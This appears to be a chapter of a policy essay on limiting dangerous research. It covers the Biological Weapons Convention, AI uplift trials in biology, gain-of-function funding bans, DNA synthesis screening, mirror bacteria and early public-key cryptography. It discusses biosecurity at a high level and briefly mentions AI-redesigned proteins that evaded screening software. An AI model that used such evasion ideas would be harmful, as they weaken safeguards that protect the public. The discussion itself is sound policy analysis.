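The Biological Weapons Convention grew out of a British proposal of 1969. That November President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the treaty also cover chemical weapons. The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and it has 189 members, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

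Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Tuzmukhamedov (2021) notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, an introduction to the treaty, that the promise doesn't mention research and leaves members free to work on defences against biological weapons. A laboratory may legally grow a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine, but growing the same bacterium in the same kind of tank to make a weapon breaks the treaty. An outsider can sometimes tell the purpose from the quantity, but would often have to know what the scientists intended.

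The Convention also has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. No member made a formal complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine and only China voted with it. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information about their high-risk laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. By March 1991 only a third had sent any, according to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

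### What the Soviet Union did under the treaty

The Soviet Union helped draft the Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines. At its peak the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people.

In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The American government suspected a weapons accident and accused the Soviet Union of cheating on the treaty, but couldn't prove it. Firm evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet weapons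 programme from the inside, and from President Boris Yeltsin, who admitted in 1992 that the programme had run from the early days of the treaty until that year.

American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar while it was under construction, but a biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory from above. The Biological Weapons Convention also allowed defensive research, which gave Soviet officials an innocent explanation for laboratories that handled deadly microbes. Still, banning research too would probably have changed little, because Soviet scientists were already breaking the ban on development and production, and a wider ban would have been even harder to check.

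After the Cold War, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add verification. A group of experts identified 21 possible measures, from monitoring publications to inspecting sites, and negotiators then spent six years on a protocol. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would miss a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and its own defence laboratories. Experience in Iraq supports the worry about cheating. UN inspectors there had wider powers than any treaty was likely to give them, and they still needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. But they did eventually expose the programme, which the Convention alone had not done.

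### Why so few programmes succeeded

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an expert on weapons proliferation, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and compared their countries' programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. In her account, money, microbes and published papers are poor predictors of success. A programme needed people with hands-on experience, and it had to keep them together for years in an organisation that let them share what they learned.

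Even the Soviet Union had trouble moving production of a biological weapon from one site to another. Its anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received written procedures and experienced staff from the military but still took several years to get the process working. Iraq spent about $100 million and employed a few hundred people on its programme. By 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads, but they would probably have spread little of their contents. South Africa's programme produced poisons for assassinations but no weapon fit for a battlefield.

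Ouagrham-Gormley also found that secrecy damages a programme. Managers who fear exposure divide the work into compartments, so scientists can't learn from each other's mistakes. If she is right, the Convention does some good even without inspectors, because it forces programmes into hiding, where they work less well.

Aum Shinrikyo had around 10,000 followers in Japan, some with advanced scientific training, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. A former graduate student in virology led its small biological team. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The anthrax was a harmless strain. Aum had more success with chemical weapons, killing 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

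These failures may have been due as much to Aum as to the difficulty of biology, since the cult was erratic and its leader impatient. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members. In 2011 they published their conclusions, comparing living with such groups to Russian roulette because a similar group with a slightly better team might succeed.

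The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 fit the idea that skill is the barrier to biological attacks. They infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, though he killed himself before any trial and some scientists still doubt the case. If the FBI was right, the skill came from defensive research that the Biological Weapons Convention permits.

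### Is the barrier falling?

Many biologists think that the need for skill protects people less each year. Commercial suppliers and machines now do work that once took a specialist months. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in 2022 that thousands of trained people could already assemble some viruses from published information. On that view, what these people lack is knowledge of which virus would cause a pandemic, so scientists should avoid trying to find out.

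AI could lower the barrier further by explaining and troubleshooting the work. Researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported in *Science* in August 2026 that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect only bacteria. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks have connected an AI model to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

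Tests of how much AI helps beginners give different results on a computer than at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved computer-based problems with or without a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their accuracy was about 5% without the model and over 17% with it. On some tests, novices with the model came close to human experts or beat them.

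Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same idea with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had only the internet, without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions or human help, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

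Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. On one basic task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

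The trial is better evidence that beginners find this work hard than that AI doesn't help them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants had some advantages over a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and materials and join the separate steps into one project. But the trial may understate the danger in other ways, because the models are now more than a year old and the participants had only four hours of training in using them.

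The study also gives mixed support to the idea that the barrier is tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show physical technique. But more than half of each group succeeded at a basic task that experts had expected to require a mentor. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND who read the participants' conversations found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Those errors are failures of explicit rather than tacit knowledge, and better models could correct them.

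### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both projects.

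This research created the dangerous viruses themselves. A technician infected with one of them might have started an epidemic, whereas nobody measuring neutrons in 1939 could have destroyed a city by accident. Pathogen research can therefore be dangerous before anyone tries to develop a weapon, and keeping the results secret does not reduce that danger.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, asked the scientists and the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before, and it had no power to enforce one. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in these experiments, which they extended to a year.

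In March the board changed its mind and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had made clear that his virus was much less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than many people had assumed. The board also judged that the details would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and heard that people who monitor bird flu could use them. Officials had meanwhile found no practical way to give the full papers only to those who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his manuscript abroad.

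The request for secrecy came too late to accomplish much. The viruses already existed, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers had read both papers. When a rule applies only at publication, a journal also has just a few weeks to make a decision that a funder could have considered for years. The more serious disputes since then have been about funding.

### From a pause to a ban on funding

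Accidents in American government laboratories in 2014 strengthened the case for acting earlier. The Centers for Disease Control may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it also sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom at NIH. In October the White House paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted.

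In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review. A health department committee would examine proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous, and NIH could then decide whether to fund them. NIH chose which projects to refer, and only a handful reached the committee. Critics took this as a sign that NIH was interpreting the rule too narrowly. The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject far more political, because some scientists and intelligence agencies suspect that it began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. Others think the virus came from animals, and the question is still unsettled.

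A broader American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline passed without a replacement, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still paying for risky work on viruses.

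The U.S. Government published new rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Agencies may not fund work that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, weakening the effect of vaccines or drugs, recreating an extinct pathogen, and creating mirror organisms. If an experiment merely might produce such an outcome, an independent panel must review it first. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a forbidden result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, a scientist or a whole institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

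The policy still allows privately funded scientists to do the work, and its drafters acknowledge that only new legislation could stop all of it. However, institutions that take federal money must report such projects every year, even when someone else pays for them. The policy exempts most purely computational research, so a scientist may use a computer to design a pathogen that the government would not pay her to make. This exemption protects a large and useful field from the ban, but it also leaves out the part of the work that AI is making easier.

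The forbidden outcomes are hard to define in advance. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of named pathogens, which are easy to apply but can omit something dangerous. The new policy requires scientists to predict what an experiment will produce, which is usually what they run the experiment to find out. The test is whether experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Applicants assess their own proposals first, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants say carry no such risk.

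### Surveillance and vaccines against accidents and misuse

Supporters of the bird flu experiments said the results would show health officials which mutations to look for in poultry and help manufacturers prepare vaccines. Anthony Fauci, who then ran the NIH institute that funds infectious-disease research, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to come from nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson quotes him in a hostile essay, *The Fauci factor*, and answers that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments began. The next pandemic after the bird flu papers was caused by a coronavirus, and Wain-Hobson says virologists have never predicted a pandemic.

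The benefit for surveillance seems real but modest. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle in 2024, virologists checked its genes for mutations known to help flu infect mammals. But they had learned about many of those mutations from natural outbreaks and less dangerous experiments, and a mutation that matters in one strain may do little in another. The benefit for vaccines is harder to find. The makers of the first Covid-19 vaccines worked from the published genome of the natural virus and earlier studies of related viruses.

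Estimates of the accident risk differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby started from a rate of about two accidental infections per thousand laboratory-years and a 5% to 60% chance that any one infection would spread out of control. That gives each laboratory a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Multiplying by the possible death toll, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier, who counted the extra precautions at his own laboratory, replied that an accident there would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

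Fouchier's figure is very hard to believe, because he assumes several precautions won't fail together, and one bad mistake can defeat them all. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic had ended, and in Beijing it spread to other people and killed one of them. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is wide, and its upper end depends on an engineered virus staying extremely deadly while becoming contagious.

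The risk of misuse depends on who can use the results. If beginners mostly fail, as they did in the Boston trial, a paper on a more contagious virus mainly helps people who already have years of training. That group is small, but it grows as equipment improves, and a paper published now will still be available to those who join it later.

A narrow ban on experiments meant to make a potential pandemic virus more contagious therefore looks reasonable, since the benefits have been small and an accident could kill millions. The case for the wider American ban is weaker. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious-disease and biosafety experts warn that it could leave the country less ready for new outbreaks. The ban's effect depends largely on how the review panel treats ordinary work, such as studying how a virus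 becomes resistant to a drug. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in its official summary that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research, but a cautious university may discourage its staff from any work close to what is banned.

Governments can also reduce accidents without deciding which questions scientists may ask. In August 2026, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy (*Request for Comment*, 2026) that would extend its safety rules from genetically altered material to all biological hazards and relax them for low-risk work. Better containment would do little to prevent misuse, but accidents are the more immediate danger of this research.

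### Screening orders for DNA

Many biologists now order their DNA from companies, which make it from a sequence the biologist sends. In 2002 American scientists assembled poliovirus from pieces made this way, and companies began checking their orders for dangerous sequences (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). A supplier compares each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, questions or refuses the order.

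For two decades, screening was largely voluntary in the United States, so companies that paid for it had to compete with others that did not. Even the companies that screened could miss a great deal. In a test that Esvelt's group reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have been flagged. A 2024 federal framework would have made screening a condition of selling to federally funded scientists, but the executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace that framework too.

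The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The government's standards institute, NIST, will test the screening software instead of relying on the companies' own claims. The rules also cover benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't cleared.

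The new policy is enforceable, but only against people who take federal money. Private laboratories and companies may still buy from anyone, and a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A bipartisan Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for the trade. The House has its own bill, but neither has become law. NTI hopes the next Congress will pass a combined version early in 2027.

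Biosecurity experts cautiously approve of the November policy. Wang (2026) relays several of their reservations in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Esvelt welcomes the rules but thinks some of the wording leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many benchtop machines are already in use and that people can alter microbes without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will get the money for so much work in so little time.

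Foreign suppliers are another gap, since a customer whom American companies refuse can order from abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that rules for selling to American customers could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want the business. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped pay for the Boston trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to Monrad and colleagues (2026) in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. It also wants enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily tell which of the remaining suppliers would accept an order.

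DNA suppliers are a much weaker chokepoint than uranium enrichment plants. There are many of them, the product is cheap, and one careless company can undo the work of the rest. But screening places little burden on honest customers. A vaccine researcher who orders a piece of a dangerous virus may have to prove who she is and wait a few days, whereas a ban on her research would end it. Screening can also be improved after a failure. In October 2025 scientists reported that AI could redesign proteins so that screening software missed some of them in computer tests. The companies had issued fixes before the paper came out.

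Screening also depends on research, because somebody has to know which sequences are dangerous before software can look for them. A research ban broad enough to stop scientists from learning what makes a virus harmful would eventually leave the list of dangerous sequences out of date. Screening also doesn't stop people who already have a pathogen. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters in 2001, the sender already had anthrax in his own laboratory and didn't need to order anything.

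## Mirror bacteria: a proposal to stop research before the thing exists

The American funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, although nobody has made one, whereas the bird flu viruses already existed when officials asked for secrecy about them. Scientists who once hoped to build mirror bacteria are asking everyone to stop at least a decade before anyone could make them. So far they have had more success than Szilard had in 1939, partly because little would be lost by giving up mirror bacteria. The main disagreement is about how much related work should also stop.

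### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, a property called chirality. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they don't fit the same other molecules, much as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. Life almost always uses only one form. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA are made of right-handed building blocks.

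A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from mirror images of the molecules in an ordinary bacterium. On its own, it should work as well as the bacterium it copied. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps, and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once. A mirror bacterium could therefore only come from a laboratory.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a 299-page technical report. They start from the fact that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If the immune system barely responded to mirror bacteria, they could multiply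 unchecked and perhaps kill the host. The same weakness might affect animals and plants, so one microbe could infect an unusually wide range of species.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species and keep exposing people, crops and wildlife to infection.

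### How much of this is inference

Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist being cut up, a step that normally comes before an immune response, and that they don't reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria's ability to get through the body's barriers is also well established. But extending the results from a single mirror protein to a whole living cell is inference, and so is everything that follows from it. The predictions for plants and invertebrates are weaker still, because biologists know less about their immune systems than about those of vertebrates.

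Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences, but they say only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They don't put a probability on such infections. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said that scientists don't have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience.

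There are also reasons to think the danger may be smaller. A mirror bacterium would be worse at using nutrients that have a handedness, though Adamala and colleagues expect it to find enough nutrients that have none. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also hinder some of the ways it infects cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a news article in Russian. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that speakers at a September 2025 workshop in Washington disagreed about the threat. They listed basic unanswered questions, such as how quickly an immune system would respond and whether mirror cells could survive in natural environments.

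The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers doubt it is prudent to call for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. They are right that the danger is speculative. But the only way to document the threat fully would be to make the organism, and the first one might escape, so Collingridge's advice to build a pilot first doesn't help.

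Scientists can still reduce the uncertainty without making a mirror cell. Speakers at the workshop suggested testing mirror molecules in animals or lab-grown miniature organs, and Adamala and colleagues support such research. These tests probably wouldn't settle how a living mirror cell would behave in a forest. Adamala and colleagues think nobody should make mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" shows that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. That evidence may never come, so the ban they propose could be permanent. A permanent ban would be hard to justify for a technology with large benefits.

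### Why stopping early looks cheap

Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the likely cost at about $500 million. James Smith, another co-author, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate $500 million to $1 billion. These are rough guesses about methods scientists haven't yet worked out. If the cost estimates are about right, a large company or a fairly small government programme could afford the work.

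Mirror bacteria would bring little benefit because most of the benefits of mirror biology come from mirror molecules, which can be made without a living cell. The body breaks these molecules down slowly and the immune system often doesn't detect them, so they could make long-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria could serve as factories for such drugs, but chemists can already make the molecules directly. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization says that better chemical synthesis could meet the medical need, and that mirror life offers few other benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. This view is partly a forecast. If synthesis stays expensive, giving up mirror bacteria could make the drugs more expensive, but that is a small loss compared with the possible harm.

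Few people would have to give anything up if this research stopped. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) knew of nobody who was trying to create mirror bacteria, and described mirror biology as a tiny fraction of synthetic biology. Kate Adamala, who leads a laboratory that builds synthetic cells, said that virtually everyone who had been interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to the Slashdot news story *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. These accounts may all be true, since a laboratory can announce a goal years before it starts work, or later drop it.

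Frédéric Joliot refused Szilard's pact when his group was weeks from publishing and needed the credit to raise money. Nobody is that close to making a mirror bacterium, and no industry depends on one. Joliot also said an agreement would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work. Such an agreement is more realistic in a small field whose leading scientists, including some in China, signed the warning.

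The long lead time also makes it safer to explain the danger. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard couldn't warn other physicists about an easy bomb without telling them how to make one, whereas no reader of the 2024 warning could make mirror bacteria for years. Publishing the warning still carried some risk, because governments and terrorists could learn from it that mirror bacteria might be a weapon. Kalra and colleagues think someone might build such a weapon in the belief that it could be controlled. They nonetheless consider secrecy infeasible, because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and destabilising, because a secret programme would make rivals suspicious.

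### The whole cell, its parts, or anything that helps

Almost everyone in the debate would forbid making a living mirror cell, but they disagree about the research that would come before it. Under the definitions used here, building a working organism from existing knowledge is development, even if university scientists do it in a laboratory.

A ban only on creating a mirror cell would leave nearly all useful science untouched, but it would be difficult to enforce in time. It may be too late to act once the cell exists, and before then an inspector would have to judge whether a project aims to create one, which researchers could easily hide.

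Adamala and colleagues would therefore stop research earlier. They want to prevent research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and also to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, a full set of mirror proteins, or an equivalent set large enough to make a cell. They also suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. They want no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine, and they want most work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue. A rule against producing a mirror genome is more workable than one about goals, because an inspector could recognise the genome without knowing what anyone meant to do with it.

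The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so a mirror ribosome could be valuable for producing drugs but could also bring a mirror cell closer. WHO reports that some scientists regard it as a red line. At the Washington workshop, Andrew Ellington said it might be one. Joel Schneider asked how steep the slope is from a mirror ribosome to a self-replicating organism, since significant technical hurdles may remain. This slope is technical, unlike the political slippery slope in the geoengineering debate, so experts could in principle measure it by working out which steps would remain after a mirror ribosome was built.

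They haven't agreed on how to do so. James Smith wanted clear technical milestones at which scientists would stop and weigh the evidence. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk, and Nicholas Adams suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a living mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, a separate project, describes the lack of an established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

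The widest limit would cover any work that shortens the path to mirror life, whatever its purpose. That would include much of mirror chemistry and ordinary synthetic biology, so it would damage those fields as a ban on nuclear physics would have damaged physics. Few people propose this, though NTI comes closer than most by suggesting that funders require a risk assessment in every proposal so that researchers stay well away from the boundary. At a panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks that try to foresee every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

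Stopping at the genome and the full set of proteins looks like the best of these options for now. It leaves most of the useful chemistry unrestricted and still keeps some distance from a living cell. Whether to restrict the ribosome too depends on how much difficult work would remain after someone made one, and the people best qualified to judge disagree about that.

### Meetings and promises

The warning led to a series of meetings. On 12 and 13 June 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted the first international conference on the subject. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists attended, and many felt that self-regulation wasn't enough, according to Slashdot. More meetings followed in Manchester, Washington and Singapore. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror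 Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General that rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The board wants a global forum to define the red lines.

This agreement is less independent than it may seem. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs, organised the Paris conference with the Institut Pasteur and asked the National Academies to hold the Washington workshop. Its advisory committee includes eleven people who co-wrote the *Science* article. The warning may still be right, and the fund invited people who disagreed with it. But bodies that rely on the same article and technical report don't add much evidence about the biology.

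The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have also said that they won't fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to the news site ECOticias. Funders give up little by making such promises, since hardly anyone was asking for the money, but the promises make it harder for a new group to start.

### What is binding

Very little of this is law. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium that a member state made as a weapon, but not one made for peaceful purposes.

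The most specific rule is the American funding ban. The U.S. government included mirror organisms in a footnote to that policy but did not mention mirror genomes, proteins or ribosomes. An agency could probably still fund work on a mirror ribosome unless experts saw a real chance that the project would produce a mirror organism. Like the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding, the ban doesn't apply to privately funded research.

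The same policy may also make an international agreement harder to reach. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States first engage China, through open scientific collaboration and shared assessments of the risk. The policy bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", and the executive order behind it names China as an example. The policy doesn't forbid collaboration, but American and Chinese scientists may find it harder to run joint experiments on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules.

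Everything else depends on voluntary restraint. That may be enough as long as making mirror bacteria requires hundreds of millions of dollars and a team drawn from a small community that has mostly renounced the work.

### If the last step became cheap

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people could attempt it. Most of that progress would come from scientists who want to develop better drugs or understand ordinary cells, and a ban on projects aimed at mirror bacteria wouldn't slow their work.

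The model of falling cost is only a rough guide, because an unsolved scientific problem doesn't get cheaper at a steady rate. In that model, research limits that barely slowed the yearly fall in cost gained much less time than a development control that multiplied the cost by five. A ban on the goal alone would probably resemble those limits, while a ban on the main components would work more like the development control, because anyone who wanted a mirror cell would have to make those components from scratch.

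Adamala and colleagues similarly want anyone who tries to make mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps, and they want regulators to review the limits regularly as research opens new ways to make them. The reviews matter because outsiders may not notice how close someone is to succeeding. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early warning signs. Orders for mirror building blocks might be one while few people buy them, but they would become less useful as a sign if mirror drugs succeeded and large orders became routine.

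A delay is also worth less here than in most of the other cases, because nobody expects adequate defences to be ready when it ends. Scientists could develop antibiotics against mirror bacteria and protect some people and crops, but they couldn't treat every wild plant and animal. Mirror viruses released to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the large and irreversible harms, according to the technical report, as quoted by the journalist Micah Hanks. If that is right, restrictions on mirror bacteria would have to hold indefinitely, including against laboratories that never signed the warning.

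## Cryptography: when the discovery is almost the whole technology

Making a mirror bacterium would take years of laboratory work even after scientists understood the principle. In cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, a programmer can sometimes turn a published mathematical result into working software within days, on a computer she already owns, leaving governments very little development to restrict. In the 1970s American officials tried to control what cryptographers published, and in the 1990s they limited which products firms could export. In late 2026 they reportedly asked AI companies to pause research on breaking codes.

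Until about 2000, officials mostly feared that strong encryption would spread and that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their communications. In 2026, they feared instead that the encryption everyone relies on would fail.

### What public-key encryption does

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally had to share a secret key first. They couldn't safely send the key over the same line as the messages, so governments and banks used couriers, which would be impractical for millions of strangers shopping online. Public-key encryption gives each person two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The private key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Browsers use these methods to confirm that a website is genuine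 and to set up a private connection to it.

RSA, the best-known method, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy while recovering them from the product is hard. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11. The public key consists of their product, 33, and a second number, here 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The recipient has a private number, 7, which she worked out from the two primes. She raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4, which is the original message. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the private number, but real keys use primes about 300 digits long.

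The mathematical method behind RSA encryption is nearly the whole invention. In 1995 the British cryptographer Adam Back wrote RSA in a few lines of code, which opponents of the export rules printed on T-shirts. Penicillin needed a scarce mould, large tanks and the cooperation of 21 firms, whereas RSA needs a computer and someone who can program it. Skill still matters. When the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, it used a cipher he had designed himself, which turned out to be weak and had to be replaced the next year.

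### Found in secret, then found again

In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal report that two people could communicate securely without sharing a secret beforehand. He had no practical method, and for more than three years his colleagues couldn't find one. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined that autumn, heard about the problem and solved it in about half an hour with what is essentially RSA. He was at home, so security rules stopped him from writing it down until the next day. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a shared key over an open line.

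GCHQ kept this work secret and made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which set out the idea of public keys and a method for agreeing on a shared key. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

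| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared secret is needed | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A method that relies on factoring (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A method of agreeing on a key in public | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

So GCHQ's secrecy hid who had been first for more than two decades, but kept the mathematics from the public for only three to seven years. The delay was that short even though conditions favoured secrecy, since governments then did nearly all serious work on cryptography and few academics studied it. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had also reached part of the idea by 1974 without knowing of Ellis or Diffie.

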